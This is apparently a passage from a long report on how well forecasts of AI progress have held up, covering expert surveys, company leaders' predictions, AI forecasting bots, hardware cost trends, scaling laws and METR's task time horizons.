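Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If the odds of solving a problem, p/(1 − p), double every few months, a score that starts at 2% rises to about 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. Someone who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and adds two points each time would expect 14% at the end instead of 57%.

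His review is biased toward finding forecasts too low, because in October 2026 forecasts for the end of the year could already have proved too low but not too high. His own median forecast for revenue at the leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may still prove too high. But the bias can't explain the forecasts that AI had beaten a year or more early.

### The question LEAP asked and the one it reported

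LEAP's first report misdescribed one of its most quoted results. It stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The survey had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of progress, with "slow" and "moderate" as the other options. Yarrow Bouchard first noticed the mistake, and titotal explained why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

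A candidate's expected share of the vote is different from her probability of winning. A pollster who expects her to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win.

Suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks 90% of panelists will choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% will choose it even if it doesn't. Her average expectation for the vote is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

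The institute scores these answers by squared error, so 36% is her best answer. She will answer 20% if she gives the single most likely result, or 23% if she misreads the question as asking for her own view. Nobody can tell from the published average which of these the experts did. At least one superforecaster on the panel has admitted to misreading the question.

The institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". It defended the design by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, whereas a vote gives a result it can score. It also pointed out that its main findings rest on other evidence. Both points are fair, but it would be better to ask the experts what they believe and, separately, how the panel will vote, as titotal suggested.

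*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) also objects that even the "slow" scenario was very ambitious. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Experts who expected less progress had no suitable option, and may have taken the slow scenario as a hint about what was normal.

LEAP's AGI question also depends on a vote, but respondents estimate the probability that a majority will agree and the year when that will happen, which avoids confusing votes with probabilities.

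### Who expected too much

AI company leaders, by contrast, have mostly overestimated the pace of progress. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but it did not reach that share in that time, at least across the industry.

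Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. That is a small error for someone planning next year's budget, but nobody knows whether it stays at most a year or grows with the lead time. If it grows in proportion, something they expect in five years could take 15.

The most important of these forecasts is Anthropic's, which is still unresolved. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, proposed counting the prediction as clearly false if, by July 2027, AI obviously couldn't automate nearly all AI research, most remote scientific work at a given company or laboratory,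 or most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. It gave the prediction a 6% chance, mainly because existing trends pointed to a later date.

AI has since progressed faster than those trends predicted. Redwood Research extrapolated that AI would complete three-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, and METR reported that level in May. OpenAI's agents have also solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which fits Anthropic's description in mathematics. The 6% figure now looks somewhat low, but AI that is seven months ahead of a trend is still far from automating most remote work.

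Jessica Taylor, who writes on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, collects AI predictions and grades them each year. Of the 11 predictions about 2025 that she graded, eight overestimated progress, one was partly right, and one was right. The eleventh, her own, underestimated it. In one of the overestimates, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. McLau's prediction counts as a miss, but it was far closer than the median answer of researchers surveyed in December 2024, which was 28 years too late.

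The State of AI Report has had similar trouble with timing. Only 33 of its 69 graded predictions (48%) were full hits, and it says its misses often had the right direction but the wrong date. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. This did not happen within the year, but by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. By its own analysis of predictions made up to 2024, it did best on what companies would build and adopt (75%, counting partial hits as half) and worst on investment and geopolitics (38% each). Its record is therefore only weak evidence that it overestimated the technology itself.

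### Why the errors go in different directions

Much of the difference comes from the kind of prediction. A prediction that AI will do a certain thing by 2025 can be wrong only by being too optimistic, so a list of such predictions cannot contain underestimates. Forecasts of benchmark scores can be too high or too low, and most have been too low.

The results also depend on whose predictions are checked. Taylor acknowledges that her collection favors people who expect impressive AI, as collections of published predictions usually do. A collection of skeptics' claims would lean the other way. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked the record of one prominent critic. Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, but its revenue grew 22% in 2025.

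Forecasters also tend to overestimate how quickly a capable system will change ordinary life. One person in Taylor's collection predicted that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months. This fits the common view that AI becomes impressive faster than it becomes useful. Revenue is evidence against that view, because even the AI Digest's very optimistic readers expected only about half of what the companies earned.

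These results suggest that different groups' AI forecasts need different corrections. Most credentialed experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, while most company leaders expected faster progress than occurred. The AI 2027 scenario, written in 2025 by people who expected very rapid progress, was also too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) puts measurable progress at about 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace. Actual progress has been between the typical panelist's forecast and the most aggressive scenario, but closer to the scenario.

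Forecasters with good records can also be wrong within months. Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. She published forecasts for 2026 that January, but wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March her forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete already seemed clearly too low.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI has also become good at forecasting. Metaculus runs regular contests between AI systems, or bots, and professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots trailed the professionals by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all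 274 bots did worse than the team of the best bots, trailing the professionals by 12 points.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's own test, gave a similar result in July 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

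Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. Its *Not So Fast* argues that many of the questions need little judgment, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. The company also suspects that some systems copy prices from prediction markets. It has an obvious interest in the answer, but copying would be a problem for AGI forecasts, because a bot that relies on good market prices has none to copy when traders are guessing. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville thought that AI couldn't compete with the best humans, but he explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) why he has changed his mind.

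None of this shows that AI can forecast AI decades ahead. The 297 scored questions in the spring contest all concerned events between January and May 2026 (Metaculus, 2026). In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) argues that researchers now need to learn how the bots' accuracy declines on less traditional questions, including conditional ones. Long lead times will be especially hard to test on past events, because today's models were trained on text that describes what happened. A fair test of whether a bot could have forecast 2020 from 2000 would need a model trained only on text from before 2000.

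## How far ahead hardware trends can be projected

Researchers can test a rule for extending a price trend on past events much more easily than they can test an AI system, because they can withhold the later prices. Computer hardware also has decades of records, including a ten-year forecast that came true about a year late and a 15-year forecast by hundreds of experts that was about six times too high.

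### Moore's forecast and its revision

By the early 1960s, manufacturers could put several electronic components on one silicon chip. Adding more components lowered the average cost per component, until the chip became so complex that too many copies came out faulty. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965) wrote that the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip, and that this number had roughly doubled every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975.

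Gordon Moore based his forecast on a line through only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He called the longer term "a bit more uncertain" but saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. The number of components on a chip doubled nine times in those ten years, the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* reports. His forecast of a roughly thousandfold rise was therefore too high by a factor of two.

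Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959 into three causes. Chips had become 20 times bigger, and finer lines had packed 32 times as many components into the same area. The remaining factor of about 100 came from designs that wasted less space. He expected the first two trends to continue, but so little wasted space remained that better designs could add at most another factor of four. He concluded that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

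"Moore's law" now usually refers to this slower rate. By 2018 Intel's processors had about a fifteenth as many transistors (the switches that make up most of a chip) as the law implied. After more than four decades, they were about four doublings, or eight years, behind.

Mollick (2006) finds the praise for Moore's law "curiously out of place", given that Moore had to revise it after ten years. The revision is a good reason not to treat it as a law of nature. But before the old rate had clearly ended, Moore explained why it couldn't last, which most people who extend trends don't do.

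### How roadmaps made the trend partly a plan

Chip companies also worked hard to make the forecast come true. In Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, Moore said it had become self-fulfilling, because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive. He thought the forecast had particularly helped his Japanese rivals. Once they saw that each generation of memory chips held four times as much as the last, they knew what to build next.

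No company could keep up the pace of Moore's law alone, since each depended on others for materials and manufacturing equipment. Moore and his associates therefore promoted the law and set up national and international roadmaps to coordinate the industry, according to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020). *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, 2002) describes an edition by 839 experts that looked 15 years ahead. They assumed that the cost of each function on a chip would keep falling by about 25% a year, worked out what the industry would have to invent, and marked where nobody yet had a solution.

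The roadmap predicted the size of components well. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* reports that manufacturers have tended to start producing new generations sooner than the roadmap expected. However, this success is weaker evidence for extending trends in general, because thousands of engineers were using the forecast as a target.

The shared plan has also become less important. Only a few companies still develop the most advanced manufacturing methods, and each keeps its roadmap secret, according to Semiconductor Digest.

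### Why processors stopped getting faster

The 2001 roadmap was much less accurate about clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second. It projected a rise from 1.7 gigahertz in 2001 to 28.8 in 2016. Processors were still running at a few gigahertz in 2020 (EDACafe, 2020).

Heat was the main reason. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that shrinking a chip's components used to make them faster without making the chip hotter. In each generation, engineers made every dimension smaller by a factor κ of about 1.4 and lowered the voltage by the same factor. This fitted κ² as many switches into the same area, each switching κ times as often and using 1/κ³ as much energy each time. The change in power per unit of area was therefore

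κ² × κ × 1/κ³ = 1.

Dennard scaling stopped working when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. At a fixed voltage, shrinking transistors by a factor of κ reduces the energy per switch only by a factor of κ, so power per unit of area rises by a factor of κ², roughly doubling with every generation. Designers had also made the problem worse by raising clock speeds faster than the transistors improved.

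The speed of a single processor had grown by more than 50% a year for 16 years. In slides on its study, the National Research Council dates the plateau to about 2004, only three years after the roadmap. In the roadmap, Allan and colleagues warned that processors built with existing techniques would exceed their power limits more than 25 times over by 2016. They expected clock speeds to grow by about 1.7 times or less per three-year generation after 2004, instead of doubling as before, but even this forecast was far too high.

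Transistors kept getting smaller and cheaper after 2004, so manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead of making one processor faster. This suits AI because its calculations are easy to split among many processors. A forecaster in 2001 would have predicted the hardware available for AI much better by projecting the cost of transistors than by projecting clock speed.

### Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts

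Showing how often such projections fail takes more than two famous trends. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and beer. For each past year, they extended the trend of the previous five years and compared the result with what happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of costs up to 20 years ahead.

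Their model is a random walk. Each year, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a steady amount μ (its drift) plus a random shock, whose typical size K is the technology's volatility. On a logarithmic scale, equal steps are equal percentage changes. Each shock has a lasting effect. If a factory fire makes chips more expensive this year, then in the model, later prices continue from the new level instead of returning to the old trend line.

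The forecaster estimates μ and K from the last m yearly changes and extends the trend by τ years. If shocks in different years are unrelated, the average squared error in the logarithm of cost is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The first τ in the last bracket comes from future shocks, which add up year by year. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend. A forecaster who gets the yearly rate slightly wrong repeats that mistake every year, so the error grows in proportion to τ and its square in proportion to τ². More past data makes this term smaller. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when a forecaster looks further ahead than the data goes back, the estimated trend is a larger source of error than future shocks.

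The fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3) accounts for K also being an estimate. It falls from 2 with five yearly changes to 1.17 with 15.

### How wide the errors get

To see what this means in practice, take K = 0.2 and m = 15. At five years the formula gives

0.04 × 14/12 × (5 + 25/15) ≈ 0.31.

The square root is 0.56, and undoing the logarithm gives a factor of about 1.75. The true cost therefore has roughly a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 1.75 of the forecast. At 20 years the factor is about 4.4.

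That sounds bad, but the projected gain grows much more. The table assumes that performance per dollar doubles every two years.

| Lead time | Projected gain | Error factor, unrelated shocks | Error factor, persistent shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5.7 times | 1.75 | 2.1 |
| 10 years | 32 times | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 20 years | 1,024 times | 4.4 | 7.3 |

If the shocks are unrelated, the 20-year forecast ranges from about a 230-fold to a 4,500-fold improvement. That range is too wide for setting a budget, but even the low end would be a very large gain. Each end is a factor of 4.4 from the middle of the range, or about two doublings, so hardware forecast for 2046 would typically arrive within about four years of that date.

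For a slower trend, even the direction can be uncertain. Solar panels had become about 10% cheaper each year, yet Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that they would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The last column of the table is more realistic. In the hindcasts, the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicted, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. A version of the model that allows for this fitted the errors well at nearly all lead times. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at the longest lead times, though there was less data for these.

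Technologies that improved faster were also more volatile. The volatility, K, was 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for DRAM, the main type of computer memory. At DRAM's volatility, a 20-year forecast based on 15 yearly changes has an error factor of about 16, even if the shocks in different years are unrelated.

The real uncertainty is probably larger still, for two reasons. Only nine of the 53 technologies have records long enough for a 20-year test, and of those nine, only transistors and DRAM are computer hardware. Farmer and Lafond also started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement over their whole records, but a forecaster in the past wouldn't have known which ones to drop.

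### Does production predict costs better than time?

The main alternative to Moore's law is Wright's law, which came from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. Under this law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production (the total number ever made) doubles. If workers and engineers learn by making things, cumulative production should predict costs better than the passage of time does.

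Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested Wright's law and Moore's law on 51 technologies, nearly all from the earlier study. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they gave it the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Nagy and colleagues (2013) had found the two roughly tied, using similar data and a different statistical model.

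The laws agree because cumulative production usually grows at a steady rate. If its logarithm rises by r a year, and the logarithm of cost changes by ω for each unit of that rise, then cost changes by

μ = ω × r

a year, which is Moore's law again. For transistors, ω was −0.849 and r was 0.582, so Wright's law predicts a drift of −0.494. The measured drift was −0.498.

Wright's law and Moore's law would give different forecasts if production growth changed. If the growth rate of transistor production (r) halved, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by 22% a year instead of 39%, while Moore's law would still predict 39%. This difference could matter a lot for AI chips, whose sales have grown unusually fast. But Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established the direction of causation. Making more chips may lower their cost, or lower costs may lead people to buy more of them.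 Anyone using Wright's law to predict costs in 2040 also has to predict production in 2040, so the law mostly replaces one uncertain forecast with another.

### What the AI chip trend supports

The latest estimate, from Epoch AI, is that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more computing performance each year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% range for the annual increase is 36% to 66%. Epoch AI calculated this from the sales and prices of 24 chips, adjusting for inflation and giving more weight to chips on which buyers spent more.

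Small differences in the annual growth rate lead to large differences in the total gain over time. After ten years, growth of 36% a year gives a 22-fold gain, while 66% gives a 159-fold gain. After 20 years, the gains are about 470-fold and 25,000-fold.

Three years of data is also too little for Farmer and Lafond's formula, which needs at least four yearly changes. This series has only two. Chips bought in 2024 were 23% better value than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 were 91% better value than those bought in 2024. Progress was slow until Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, released a new generation called Blackwell. A forecaster who looked only at the first 18 months would have projected growth of about 6% a year.

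A comparison over a longer period makes the 49% annual growth rate more believable. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016. That is also about 49% a year, though this compares only two chips.

A rough long-range forecast can combine these nine years of growth with the volatility of transistors. If shocks persist as they did in the hindcasts, AI chips in 2035 would give about 54 times as much performance per dollar as in 2025, with a two-in-three chance that the gain is between about 10 and 290 times. The 54-fold gain would typically arrive within about four years of 2035. Applying the volatility of transistors to AI chips is a guess, and they could easily be more volatile.

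Prices add another uncertainty, because part of what buyers pay is profit. Google's TPU v6e gives about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold in late 2025, partly because Epoch AI bases the TPU's price on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. If competition forced Nvidia to charge less, performance per dollar would jump without any technical progress.

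### What hardware projections miss

The model does not account for physical limits. The last edition of the old international roadmap projected that the gate, a key part of the transistor, would stop getting shorter in about 2020, according to Semiconductor Digest. After that, manufacturers would have to fit in more transistors by stacking them. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors include some from past trends that broke, so the formula partly allows for such problems. With K = 0.2, 15 yearly changes and persistent shocks, the error factor at 15 years is about 4.9, so the roadmap's sixfold miss on clock speed looks only slightly unusual. But the model assumes that growth returns to its old rate after a setback. Growth in clock speeds never did, so the error in that projection increases every year.

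New chip designs can make a projection too low. In 2011 the National Research Council suggested chips specialized for particular calculations as a way around the power limit, and AI chips are now a very successful example. Epoch AI's measure also leaves out one of their advantages. It multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores no higher, even though AI systems can often use the shorter numbers with little loss of quality. On the other hand, the measure uses the maximum speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, which real programs rarely reach.

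The least reliable step in forecasting AI from hardware trends is the inference from cheaper hardware to more capable AI, as Moravec's hardware forecast showed. Cheaper chips also explain only part of the growth in computing used for AI. Training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). On a logarithmic scale, a 49% yearly gain in computing per dollar accounts for about a quarter of that growth, and higher spending accounts for most of the rest.

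Better software matters even more to what users pay. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of about five to ten each year. Chips that improve by 49% a year would cut that price by only a third a year. The ten-year chip forecast above has an error factor of 5.4, so a hardware error of that size in 2035 would matter about as much as a one-year error in forecasting this wider progress.

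## Extrapolating scaling laws and benchmark scores

Hardware forecasts are of little use for predicting AI unless forecasters can also predict what more computing power will achieve. Scaling laws are the most precise tool for this, but they predict only a model's average error on text. Most people want to know which tasks AI will be able to do, and forecasters usually try to predict this by extrapolating benchmark scores.

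### What a scaling law predicts

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text, which is a word or part of a word. Its error is low if it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the errors of many models, that relates this error to the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from:

error = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ.

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the lowest loss any model could reach, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited data.

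Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula to more than 400 models and found E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it an error of

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Gopher, an older model, had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on about a fifth as much text, which took about as much compute. The formula predicts a higher error for Gopher, 1.99, and Chinchilla was in fact the better model.

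Progress towards the floor is slow. Halving the middle term takes 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the last term takes 12 times as much text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so halving the distance to the floor takes about 90 times as much compute. At the recent rate of fivefold a year, compute would grow that much in just under three years.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had already found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten). OpenAI later reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

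However, two formulas that agree where there is data can disagree far beyond it. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed part of Hoffmann's data and found an error floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. Their version gives Chinchilla an error of 1.97, which is 0.03 or 0.04 above the original figure, but the floors differ by 0.13. The formula also contains no dates and assumes that training methods stay the same, so anyone using it to forecast 2040 has to predict model sizes, data and methods separately.

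### Why a low error does not reveal what a model can do

An error of 1.94 is an average over all kinds of text, and a particular skill may affect very few of the tokens. The error therefore doesn't show whether a model can fix a bug or add up a bill. To predict a skill, forecasters have to link the error, or the compute used to train the model, to a test score.

That link is usually S-shaped. The score stays near zero, or near the level of guessing, while the test is too hard. It climbs steeply once models begin to solve the tasks, then flattens near the maximum. Scores from before the climb give forecasters almost nothing to extrapolate, because every model could score 1% whether the climb is one year away or ten.

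Some benchmark scores rise so steeply with model size that they seem to jump. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks, including arithmetic, on which models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size and then suddenly did much better.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps come from how the tests are scored. Suppose an answer has five digits, and a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%. Its chance of getting the whole answer right, p⁵, rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. A test that gives no partial credit would show a jump even though the skill improved steadily. More than 92% of the jumps they examined on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, occurred under two scoring methods, neither of which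 gave credit for nearly correct answers.

Many of the jumps probably do come from the way benchmarks are scored, but knowing this only helps a forecaster who has a smoother score. People who use AI also tend to need the whole answer to be right. And some jumps seem to remain when the scoring is changed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models did no better than chance, even by smoother measures, until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level.

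OpenAI had similarly mixed results when predicting GPT-4's performance. It predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems fairly well from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But on one reasoning task, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

The problem is worse for skills that nobody has thought to test. Erdil's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) argues that extrapolation is fairly reliable for tasks AI can already do to some degree, but not for tasks it can't do at all. His example is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table left out answering questions, generating images, programming and mathematics, which were among AI's most noticeable abilities by 2025. A forecaster could have correctly predicted progress on everything in the table without anticipating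 any of these abilities.

### How large the errors have been

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) extrapolated from smaller models to ones trained with ten times as much compute, then compared the predictions with the larger models' actual scores. The average error was 6 percentage points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks combined into one score, and 18 points on individual BIG-Bench tasks. Combining tasks reduces the average error because some of the errors on individual tasks cancel out.

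An error of 6 points is quite good, but the compute used by the leading models grows tenfold in only about 17 months, so the result is little evidence of how accurate a forecast ten years ahead would be. The test also used the larger models' actual compute, which a real forecaster would have had to predict.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tested six forecasting methods on 38 existing models. They then forecast that the best AI systems would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified, the test of real software problems, by the start of 2026. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. They had warned that their forecasts might be too low, but this one was 6 points too high. Because the maximum score is 100%, it could have been at most 13 points too low.

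### How fast a benchmark expires

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. People could solve all of them, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize.

Going from 1% to 70.3% in eight months means the odds of success doubled about once a month. Nobody could have calculated that rate from the March scores, because they were all at the bottom of the curve. A forecaster would also have needed to specify the setup, which changed the same model's score by 30 points.

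ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case, but many benchmarks last only a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that some saturate within months. So a trend in one benchmark's scores can't extend far, however well it fits. Forecasters who want a longer trend need a scale without a maximum.

### How METR measures the task time horizon

METR's task time horizon is the most widely used scale of this kind. The team behind AI 2027 has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

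METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks in the version METR introduced in January 2026, there were no usable measurements, so METR used an expert's estimate. AI systems then attempt each task several times. For each system, METR fits the curve

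log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t),

where p is the system's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. A more capable system has a higher a, and b shows how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the t at which the right-hand side is zero, or 2^(a/b).

The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon. If doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, it is a quarter as long, because an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1 and a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1.

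A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work on its own. AI is typically several times faster than people on tasks it completes. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a system has even odds on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

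| AI model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

(GPT-5's horizon was about 2.3 hours before METR changed its tasks in January 2026.)

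METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that AI can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

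### What a small change in the doubling time does

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the same doubling time for the whole period, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks, since the old set gave a doubling time of 165 days for models released since 2023.

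These differences have a large effect over long lead times, because a horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) over m months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 5 years | Growth in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 380 times | 145,000 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 33,000 times | 1.1 billion times |
| 3 months | 16 times | 1 million times | 1.1 trillion times |

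Five years of growth from tasks that take a 40-hour week leads to tasks that take about eight working years at the slowest rate and 650 working years at the middle rate.

Forecast dates are much less sensitive to the doubling rate. Going from 40-hour tasks to tasks of one working year (2,000 hours) takes 5.6 doublings, which is 3.3 years at the slowest rate and 1.4 years at the fastest. A forecaster could therefore be very wrong about the horizon in 2031 but miss the date it passes a given length by only about two years.

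### What the critics found

METR's measurements are weakest for long tasks, which matter most for forecasting. Before the November update, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had measured human times for only five. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Opus 4.6's range of 5.3 to 66 hours is so wide because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could be used to locate its limit. David Rein of METR stressed how noisy the estimate was, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

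The results also depend on how the data are analyzed. METR (2026) found that correcting a mistake in its statistical model lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and changed those of earlier models less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. If those times are off by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the models equally doesn't change the slope of the trend. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. METR may have introduced one by hiring stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data.

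METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, two statisticians at Berkeley questioned this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve and found that it was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that 30-minute tasks were hardly harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

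Their curve predicted AI systems' success on tasks withheld from the fit better than METR's did, by every measure they used. The advantage was mostly on GPT-4-era models, and the two methods nearly agreed on the strongest models. They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but they question whether the line will stay straight beyond the tasks available now, which take up to 30 hours. If there is another flat stretch between a week and a month, the horizon could quadruple with very little real improvement. A steep stretch would make rapid improvement look like stagnation.

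The idea of a long task may also stop making sense. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that one person usually has to do an hour of debugging from start to finish, but a team can divide up a month of software work. A year-long project may be many shorter tasks. If so, an AI system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of almost any size, and a one-year horizon would mean little more than a two-week one. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a large project well can itself take months.

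### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Ho and colleagues avoid human times by linking benchmarks to each other. A model that has taken both an easy test and a hard one shows how much harder the second is, and a chain of such overlaps can connect models that never took the same test. Their formula is

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score rises. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

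They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula doesn't include dates, yet the capability of the best models rose in nearly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65).

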